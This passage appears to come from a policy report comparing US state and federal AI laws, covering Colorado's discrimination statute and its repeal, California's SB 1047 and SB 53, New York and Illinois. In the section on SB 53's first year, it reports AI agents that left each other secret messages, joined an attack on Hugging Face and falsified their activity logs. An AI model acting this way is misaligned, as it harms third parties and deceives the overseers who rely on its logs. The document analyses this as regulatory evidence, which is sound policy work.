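| Explanation after rejection | The main reasons, the program's contribution, and the data and its sources | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the program's role; details of the program and data on request |
| Correcting wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
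| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem; this grace period ends in 2030 |

Suppose first that the program rejected the applicant because of a debt they had already repaid. Under either law, the applicant could find out what kind of data the lender used, have the mistake corrected and ask a person to reconsider. The 2026 law is better drafted on human review, which the 2024 law did not define. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and must not simply default to the program's output.

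Now suppose that all the data is correct, but the program gives low scores to people from certain neighbourhoods, so the lender rejects far more Hispanic applicants than white applicants with similar finances. The 2026 law does very little about this. The applicant cannot have the score corrected, and the reviewer may well find the rejection reasonable because they see only one file. No one at the lender has to check for the pattern. The 2024 law would have required the lender to look for it every year and allowed the attorney general to demand the assessment.

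EPIC's objection to the repeal mainly concerns that second kind of case. EPIC lists the duty of care, risk programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general as important safeguards that the legislature removed. It also complains that the law exempts many of the organisations most likely to use software for such decisions. Most health-care providers, for instance, are exempt except as employers, and insurers are exempt in their insurance business if they already follow the state's rules on insurance algorithms.

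Supporters of the new law reply that discrimination is still illegal. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its outcomes. The statute preserves existing claims under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and following its notice rules is no defence against them. A developer may be liable in such a lawsuit alongside the lender, in proportion to its fault, if the lender used the program as the developer intended. Holland & Knight (2026) note a related rule that voids contract clauses that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination onto its business partner. A developer therefore has some financial reason to test its program even though no regulator requires it.

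This reply partly overstates what the repeal added. The 2024 law also preserved existing discrimination claims, and it already gave the applicant rights to notice, correction and human review, in some respects in a stronger form. The right to human review is weaker now, for example, because a lender can more easily claim that a review would cost too much than that it is technically impossible. The liability rules are a real addition, but they help only someone who already has enough evidence to sue. The repealed assessments would have been one source of that evidence, though not an easy one, because the 2024 law kept the copies that companies gave the attorney general out of public records.

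Supporters' better argument is that the old law had never protected anybody. By spring 2026, the governor had reservations about it, a constitutional challenge was pending, and the attorney general had agreed not to enforce it. Applicants may be better off with a weaker right that actually takes effect.

### What each coalition gave up

Two coalitions had formed around the 2024 law. Rodriguez, his co-sponsors and groups such as EPIC wanted companies to prevent discrimination by AI. TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association and other business groups wanted lighter rules and said strict ones would drive start-ups out of Colorado.

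Rodriguez's side conceded more because it gave up the duty of care, which had put into law its belief that the state should make companies prevent discrimination. The advocacy coalition framework would class that as a policy core belief. His coalition kept a set of individual rights and the attorney general's power to write detailed rules. Businesses accepted those rights and the limits on their contracts. They also lost the presumption of reasonable care and the NIST defence, which had softened the duty and were removed with it. Banks lost the exemption that the 2024 law gave them if their regulators imposed equivalent rules, although lenders can combine the new notice with the one that federal credit law already requires.

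This outcome fits poorly with the framework's hypothesis that a programme's policy core survives as long as the coalition that created it stays in power, unless a higher jurisdiction imposes a change. Democrats controlled Colorado's legislature and governorship throughout, and Rodriguez was the lead sponsor of both laws. Federal pressure helps explain the timing, but no court had struck the law down, and the promise to revise it came almost two years before the lawsuit. A better explanation is that the coalition behind the law never included the governor. Polis acted as a broker by convening the working group, but he was hardly neutral. According to EPIC, he even supported a proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

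The final deal looks more like the framework's "hurting stalemate". Business faced a law due to take effect on 30 June, and the law's supporters faced a lawsuit in which they could have lost the whole law. The option of going to court seems to have encouraged a settlement here, though it can also discourage one.

### Is the narrowing typical?

Maroney's Connecticut bill failed again in 2025, passing the state Senate but dying in the House after Lamont renewed his opposition. Connecticut has since passed a different law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that it began to apply on 1 October 2026 and requires employers to disclose in their official layoff notices whether AI was involved. This requirement is much narrower than a duty to prevent discrimination.

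Virginia's legislature passed a bill with a Colorado-style duty of care in early 2025, but the Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed it in March, arguing that it would harm jobs and investment. In Texas, the first draft of a bill by the Republican legislator Giovanni Capriglione contained similar duties. The version that Texas enacted in June 2025 instead bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate, and specifies that an unequal effect is not enough to prove intent. The lender's program would probably be legal under that law as long as nobody meant it to disadvantage Hispanic applicants.

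Colorado's duty of care therefore fails the tests of being copied, being in force and surviving revision. The three other states also show that the narrowing had no single cause. Democratic governors in Connecticut and Colorado resisted the bills for much the same reasons as Virginia's Republican governor, and in Texas the sponsor cut the duties himself.

*Regulating AI*, the study of state committees, offers some evidence of how legislators understood the problem beforehand. It found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and analysed the 18 reports they had published. Discrimination was among the most frequently mentioned risks, appearing in 61 percent of the reports. Half warned that AI might work less well for some groups than for others, compared with 17 percent of the academic papers and other documents in the comparison set. Yet the reports described harms as individual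 and treated bias as fixable through a risk assessment of the model. They seldom considered whether policing or lending was already so unequal that no adjustment to a model would be enough.

The committees also heard a lot from industry. New Jersey's report called for attention to underserved communities, but 19 of its 35 outside contributors came from industry and three from civic groups.

These findings explain the form of Colorado's 2024 law better than they explain its repeal. Committees that reduced bias to a matter of risk assessment thought much as the law's drafters did. But the repeal removed the risk assessments too, and left it to each rejected applicant to request a review. Similarly, Texas's advisory council proposed to "mandate risk assessments for high-risk AI deployment", but the legislature passed a law based on intent. Both legislatures dropped even risk assessment, which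 scholars criticise as too narrow a response to discrimination.

The study cannot show how common this is, because it examined reports and did not follow the resulting bills. It also counted a risk as present even if a report mentioned it only briefly. The bills in the four states are more direct evidence, but four states is a small sample.

None of the 18 reports discussed AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, a risk that appeared in 48 percent of the comparison documents. In these states, at least, the discrimination bills lost to worries about cost and innovation rather than to a rival concern about losing control of AI.

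### Rules, lawsuit and start date

The new law is due to apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (20 November 2026) still expected it to start on time. By that date, the attorney general must adopt rules on what rejected applicants must be told and how human review should work. The law gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work will need 0.4 of a full-time post.

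Weiser's office published a first draft in August. According to the Taiwanese news service Sun Media, the office asked for views on a low and a high threshold for when software "materially influences" a decision. A revised draft followed on 6 October, and a public hearing on 26 October. Much of the argument is about which decisions the law covers. A high threshold could let a lender avoid every duty under the law by having an employee glance at the software's score before rejecting an applicant.

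At the hearing, EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules, while technology companies, banks and other businesses asked for more time. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser has said that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, but Crenshaw objects that such a statement does not bind anyone in future. Rejected applicants should worry about this uncertainty too, since most failures to send a notice will be neither egregious nor intentional.

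The xAI lawsuit could delay enforcement further. The April order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 one during that legislative session. EPIC thinks the repeal may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, because it removed many of the disputed provisions. But Mills reported in October that the case was still pending and enforcement still suspended. If the court has not ruled by January, the lender will be legally required to explain its rejections, but the attorney general, who alone can enforce that requirement, will be unable to do so.

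## Catastrophic-risk laws in California, New York and Illinois

In the spring of 2024, while Colorado was passing its law on AI that helps make decisions about people, California's legislature was debating Senate Bill 1047, which addressed models so capable that they might help kill large numbers of people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder bill, Senate Bill 53, and New York and Illinois followed with close copies. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, whereas Colorado repealed its duty to prevent discrimination before that duty took effect.

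### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, aimed SB 1047 at the largest developers. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) explains that the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a computing threshold adapted from the 2023 federal executive order. It also covered companies that spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning such a model (training it further for a new purpose). The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass-casualty events, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and help with biological or nuclear weapons.

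A developer would have had to:

- use reasonable care to avoid causing or enabling a critical harm
- write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted version and review it every year
- assess each model for critical harms before using or releasing it, and add suitable safeguards
- keep the ability to fully shut down the models it controlled
- hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance

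Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model can guide a moderately skilled person through making a dangerous virus. The developer adds a filter, finds that testers still sometimes get past it, and releases the model anyway. If someone then used the model in an attack, SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue and argue that a careful developer would have waited. A good protocol would have counted in the developer's favour, but a court could still have found the release careless.

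Wiener had softened the bill before the final votes. Early drafts would have created a state division to oversee developers and made them liable to criminal penalties for perjury if they certified a model falsely. Amendments removed both provisions, narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care. The state Senate passed an earlier version 32 to 1 in May 2024, and the Assembly passed the amended bill in late August by roughly three to one.

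### Who fought over the bill

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle legislation on national security. Anthropic suggested amendments, got some of them, and then gave the bill measured support. The company expected that models could enable serious misuse in as little as one to three years.

AI researchers were also divided. Yoshua Bengio, who soon afterwards helped draft the EU's code of practice, called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation", and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, also supported it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University thought it would damage open models, which anyone can download and adapt, because nobody would build on a model that its developer might have to shut down. The amended bill partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown requirement to models under the developer's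 control.

Opposition to the bill extended well beyond the companies it would have regulated. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists the investment firm a16z, the California Chamber of Commerce and even the Association of National Advertisers among the opponents. It uses an example from the policy analyst Dean Ball, in which a hacker asks a chatbot to write a professional-sounding email and uses it to steal passwords from a water treatment plant. The developer could hardly have known what the email was for. The example is fair for misuse that looks innocent, but it has little bearing on a developer whose own tests have found a specific danger. Many of the page's other complaints concern the perjury threat, which the legislature removed.

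Democrats controlled both houses of the legislature that passed the bill, and other Democrats led the opposition to it. Nancy Pelosi, the former US House Speaker, criticised it. Eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, while some technology executives called them "science fiction". Representative Zoe Lofgren thought legislators should concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as misinformation, discrimination and job losses. Wiener replied that other bills dealt with many of those risks.

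Lofgren cited harms that concern rights groups to argue against SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. Her letter doesn't show that rights groups opposed the bill. In Brussels a year earlier, rights groups and AI-safety groups had both wanted binding rules for general-purpose models, so the two framings can support the same law or compete for a legislator's attention.

Under the advocacy coalition framework, the opponents look more like an alliance of convenience than a coalition with a shared policy core. They agreed that Newsom should not sign the bill, but Li was worried about academic research, OpenAI wanted federal rules, and some trade groups wanted hardly any rules at all.

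### The reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his announcement (Governor of California, 2024), he called the bill well-intentioned but objected that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment. He wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". States Newsroom's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) reports that he also thought small models could be "equally or even more dangerous" and objected to strict standards for "even the most basic functions" of large ones. He wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science", a phrase that the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, later quoted against him.

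The first objection follows the logic of the EU's high-risk rules, which regulate AI by its use. The complaint about small models would justify a broader law. Newsom then signed SB 53, which fits neither objection because it also covers only the largest models, regardless of how customers use them, and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenues. The change in the duties therefore better shows what he found unacceptable. Industry pressure probably mattered too, though it's hard to say how much.

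### How an expert group changed the argument

Newsom announced a group of experts along with the veto. Its leaders included Li, who had opposed the bill, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group served as a policy broker, and Wiener had good reason to accept its terms because Newsom could veto the next bill as well.

The group published its report in June 2025 and recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Developers would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies would check that evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the problem this was meant to solve as an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators who act too early may lock in ineffective rules and those who wait may leave society exposed. A law that forces companies to produce evidence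 is useful in either case.

Opponents of SB 1047 had treated uncertainty about catastrophic risk as a reason to leave developers alone, while the expert group treated it as a reason to make them disclose what they knew. The governor had asked for evidence, so he could hardly object to a bill that collected it. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it hears about serious incidents, though they are not neutral judges of the approach, since Cuéllar is a co-author and has since joined Anthropic.

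In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, basing it on the group's recommendations. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* repeats the phrase "trust, but verify". Lobbying continued until the end of the session, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions along the way. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it was the first state bill on potentially catastrophic AI risks to become law.

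### What SB 53 kept and what it gave up

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the definition covers only cases where the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

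| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Training cost above $100 million and above a computing threshold | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care to avoid critical harms | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
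| Shutdown | Must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents |
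| Enforcement by the attorney general | Damages, court orders and, in limited cases, civil penalties | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

Under SB 53, the developer of a model that can help create a virus must describe in its framework how it tests for such abilities and how it responds to them. When it releases the model, it must publish a summary of the test results. It breaks the law if it lies about the results or departs from its framework. If the framework allows a release with an imperfect filter, the developer has complied with SB 53 even if the release was unwise. People injured in an attack would have to rely on ordinary liability law.

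Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre. The shift to transparency left his side's account of the problem intact. State law now recognises that the most capable models could cause a catastrophe, and it imposes duties on their developers before anyone has been hurt. Both positions are policy core beliefs, and the opponents who had called the danger hypothetical lost on both.

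His side also made a policy core concession, because the state gave up deciding how careful a developer has to be. A court could have decided that under SB 1047, but under SB 53 the developer decides, and the attorney general can only hold the developer to that decision. The shutdown requirement is harder to classify. A particular policy instrument is normally secondary, but this one was SB 1047's only guarantee that somebody could stop a model already doing harm. The reporting deadline and the choice of agency were clearly secondary.

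The supporters of Colorado's AI law made the same core concession. In 2024 both states' bills required reasonable care, one to prevent discrimination and the other to prevent catastrophe, but neither of the laws that followed does. The states rejected an open-ended duty of care in both fields, so they did not simply favor addressing catastrophic risk over protecting rights.

Critics found SB 53 weak even as a transparency law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". This dependence on tips makes whistleblower protection important, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion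 of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed the group the law protects. The law probably doesn't cover an engineer on a product team who notices that colleagues have skipped a required test, although general employment law may still help.

The penalties are also small. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The EU can fine a model provider up to 3 percent of annual revenue.

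### New York changes its bill to match

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had passed SB 53. The bill, by the Democratic assembly member Alex Bores, was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and required developers to adopt a safety policy before deploying a model. It also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

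New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it. The policy-tracking firm MultiState (2025) predicted that Governor Kathy Hochul would use this power to bring the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, because matching laws would weaken the industry's complaint about a "patchwork" of state rules and its case for federal preemption. Hochul did so when she signed the bill in December 2025. The amended law adopts California's main thresholds and its system of published frameworks, drops the prohibition on risky releases, and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

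Like Wiener, Bores lost a legal standard that could forbid a release. He kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, New York can also write detailed rules under the law, and large developers must file ownership information with the state.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois legislators considered several approaches before they settled on this one. In 2025 Representative Daniel Didech proposed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), which included annual outside audits. A rival bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected developers, such as the developer of the virus-capable model, from liability to victims of critical harms if they had not caused the harms intentionally or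 recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

On 29 May 2026 the legislature adopted Senate Bill 315 instead of either text. The bill combines the template from California and New York with annual audits. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the House vote was unanimous and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against the bill. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Latham & Watkins give 1 January 2027 as the date it takes effect, but developers do not need a framework or an audit until January 2028.

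| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Ownership filing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

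The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

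Dougherty reports that New York already requires one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the audit requirement as an Illinois addition. In either case, Illinois is the first state to require annual audits.

TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that private auditors would have to make subjective judgements about safety without national standards. Such standards can take a long time to develop, as the EU's standards bodies have shown. But Illinois auditors would need to make fewer such judgements than TechNet suggests, because they mainly compare what a developer did with what its framework and the statute required.

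This is also the audit's main weakness. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped to shape the bill, told Dougherty that a developer could do everything in its framework, have an auditor confirm it, and still release something dangerous. The virus-capable model, for example, could pass the audit. An audit does make it harder for a developer to promise a test and then skip it, which the attorney general would otherwise be unlikely to discover.

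Even so, US legislatures have copied the catastrophic-risk framing more clearly than either of the others. Three states have enacted substantially the same duties for the same companies. Illinois legislators told Dougherty that the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market, so a large developer is unlikely to avoid all of them.

### Few companies or familiar duties?

The EU's 2026 amendment suggested that duties last longer when they burden few companies, and the state laws seem to fit this explanation. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies covered in Illinois, and few other companies have both a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million. Legislators who vote for an AI catastrophe law are therefore unlikely to hear local employers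 complain about compliance costs. Colorado's law, by contrast, would have reached employers and lenders across the state.

SB 1047 is difficult to reconcile with this explanation, because it also covered only a few developers and Newsom vetoed it. Opponents did persuade many others, including start-ups and universities that built on open models, that the bill would affect them, so many more companies felt threatened than had duties under it. But trade groups with broad memberships also fought the later bills. Newsom signed SB 53 even though the Software & Information Industry Association called it "overly prescriptive", and Hochul signed the RAISE Act even though NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked her to veto it.

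The later laws may instead have passed because they mostly require what the leading developers were already doing. Several of those companies had published safety frameworks before SB 53, partly because of voluntary commitments they made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Under the Illinois statute, a developer can meet its duty to publish a transparency report by including the required information in a "system card", the document that companies already publish with new models.

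This explains the contrast between 2024 and 2025 better. The number of companies with duties hardly changed between the two bills, but the duties came much closer to existing practice, and the developers' positions changed with them. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported the Illinois bill. Its position on SB 53 is less clear. The United States Studies Centre describes soft support from OpenAI and Meta, but Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* reports that both lobbied against it.

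Writing existing practice into law is still useful because companies can abandon voluntary practices. The Future of Life Institute found in its latest safety index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The state laws require companies to have a framework, but they would not have stopped these companies from weakening theirs. The Illinois statute, for example, lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

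OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois audit requirement even though it went beyond what any state had required, so the familiarity of the duties does not explain their support. They may have accepted the audit to get uniform rules. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April that aligned laws in the three states could set a "de facto national direction". A developer that expects to be regulated has good reason to prefer one template to fifty different laws, particularly if Congress might later adopt that template.

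Regulating only a few companies therefore seems to help a bill become law, but it was not enough to save SB 1047. California's later bill became law because its duties were close to existing practice, and the wish for a single template helped such laws spread to other states. The evidence is limited to one veto and three laws, each signed by a Democratic governor. New York and Illinois also copied California, so their laws are not independent evidence of why such laws pass.

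### What SB 53 missed in its first year

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread an ambiguous passage. The dispute shows a practical problem with holding companies to promises they write themselves, since they benefit when the wording is vague.

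A more serious test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, an independent report by the research organisation METR found that about 1,200 AI agents had discovered a message board where they left each other secret messages, and that 700 of them had joined the attack. Some had falsified parts of their activity logs.

OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". According to O'Melveny's summary of the definition, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The falsified logs come closer to qualifying, since the law also covers models that deceive their developer to avoid monitoring, but it makes an exception for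 tests designed to provoke such behaviour. The state could have argued that this exception did not apply because the test was of hacking skill, not deception, but it chose not to.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about the duty to report it, because the bill counted a model acting on its own initiative as an incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. It is less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. An annual audit might have missed the software flaw that the models exploited, and a shutdown capability helps only if somebody notices in time. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own test until days after Hugging Face had detected it.

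Outside investigators relied on OpenAI for access. OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A state auditor with legal powers would not have had to accept those terms. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

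Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack, but no fine under SB 53 is publicly known. In 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised summaries of incidents, which will provide the first official statistics under the law (McGuireWoods, 2025). The summaries may be short if the office keeps to its reading of the law.

### California returns to the vetoed ideas

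The attack changed the politics in California within weeks. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called for amendments to SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Newsom signed a law that sets up certification for independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks. On 18 September he issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

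California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives its reasons in language he had avoided in 2024. It cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat their developers' security measures. According to MyNewsLA's *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances `Kill Switch'* (2026), the order directs the state's Government Operations Agency to speed up the new oversight laws, and companies could eventually be required to build an emergency shutdown.

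The attack was an "internal shock" in the terms of the advocacy coalition framework. It explains why ideas that the governor had rejected as too strict came back so quickly, but not why the template spread, because Pritzker signed the Illinois law about two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The expert group's approach also made the return easier, because a law presented as a way to gather evidence is hard to defend unchanged once the evidence is alarming.

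The revival still consists mostly of instructions to officials. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced "next steps" on mandatory safety standards. A kill switch will bind developers only if the state turns those steps into enforceable rules. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will make much of that decision.

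## Federal bills and voluntary commitments in the United States

Developers of frontier models have legal duties in California and will soon have them in New York and Illinois. As of early December 2026, no federal AI statute imposes comparable duties. Members of Congress have been discussing one since 2023, and much of the debate has been about whether states may regulate in the meantime.

### How senators first defined the problem

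In 2023 and 2024 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, chaired by the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed all six, which produced 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the statements by theme and looked for ideas that senators took up from industry witnesses.

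One such idea was that AI would bring enormous benefits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the first hearing that his company was building tools that might one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems could not do this. At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's qualification.

Another idea was that nobody could stop the technology. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker both compared AI to a genie that had left its bottle. At one hearing, Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause in development, although two of the witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the open letter asking for one.

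Leach calls the remaining idea "AI nationalism". On this view, American companies build technology that carries American values, and heavy regulation could make the country lose its lead. IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses rather than of the technology itself.

Leach argues that these ideas drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing, such as discrimination and damage to the environment. The witness list gives this some support, since nobody from a civil-rights organisation testified at the first five hearings. Leach's claim that industry dominated is weaker. Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the paper's own total is 21. Its appendix lists eight serving technology executives, three of them from small companies that work on synthetic voices or deepfake detection. The count reaches ten only if it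 includes Bengio and the psychologist Gary Marcus, whom the appendix places in both academia and industry. Leach also picked representative quotations without counting how often each idea came up.

The paper overstates its case when it says that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider limits on the companies. OpenAI was openly asking for licences for powerful models in 2023, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, and in September of that year Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to issue them. The catastrophic-risk framing therefore had prominent witnesses in the Senate from the start, and a remedy sponsored by senators from both parties. Discrimination was much less well represented at these hearings.

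### From Biden's order to the campaign against state laws

President Joe Biden acted before Congress did, issuing an executive order on 30 October 2023 that drew on all three framings. It required developers to report very large training runs and the results of safety tests, using a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It also called for technical testing guidelines and told federal agencies to combat discrimination by algorithms in areas such as housing.

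Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, ending the reporting duty after less than fifteen months. A president can cancel a predecessor's order without Congress. The order's threshold of 10^26 computing operations has lasted longer because three states wrote it into statutes.

Trump's allies in Congress then tried to block state AI regulation for ten years through a clause in the 2025 tax and spending bill. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) records that the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1, and that Congress later declined to put a similar moratorium in the annual defence bill. The clause offered no federal safeguards in place of the state ones, so even senators who disliked particular state laws had reason to reject it.

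In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and a month later he signed an order that aimed for a "minimally burdensome" one (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that the ban might force AI models to give false answers. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents legislators of both parties, opposed any attempt to override state AI laws, "whether through executive action or legislation" (S&P Global, 2025).

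An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration relied on lawsuits and political pressure. The Justice Department moved to join xAI's case against Colorado over the state's AI discrimination law. In Utah, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia sponsored a bill on frontier models. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state Senate after a letter from the administration, and that Fiefia then unseated a state senator. The White House opposed both measures although they addressed different risks, which suggests that it objected mainly to states regulating AI.

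### The 2026 proposals and the dangers they address

The 2025 moratorium had shown that Congress would not override the states without something in exchange, and in 2026 the Republican representative Jay Obernolte offered federal rules. LawAI, a legal research institute, writes that he spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill with preemption before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as a reason for agreeing. Their draft was the first of several proposals, nearly all of them about catastrophic risks.

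| Proposal | Danger it addresses | Main remedy | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, 4 June | Catastrophic risk, with separate parts on layoffs, fraud and cybersecurity | Published safety frameworks, outside audits, incident reports | Discussion draft; its core became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Catastrophic risk | The same, plus emergency orders against a model | Not passed; Trahan has revised it |
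| Senate duty-of-care draft, September | Catastrophic risk, with the emphasis on biological and nuclear weapons | Duty to take reasonable precautions; power to block a release | Talks stalled before the elections |
| Sanders bill, 23 September | Superintelligence itself | A ban | Not passed |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Power to block a release | A company's proposal to lawmakers |
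| MONITOR Act, December | Dangerous frontier models | Official approval before release | Newly introduced |
| SAFE AI Act, December | Dangerous frontier models and AI that improves itself | Government testing and safety standards | Discussion draft |

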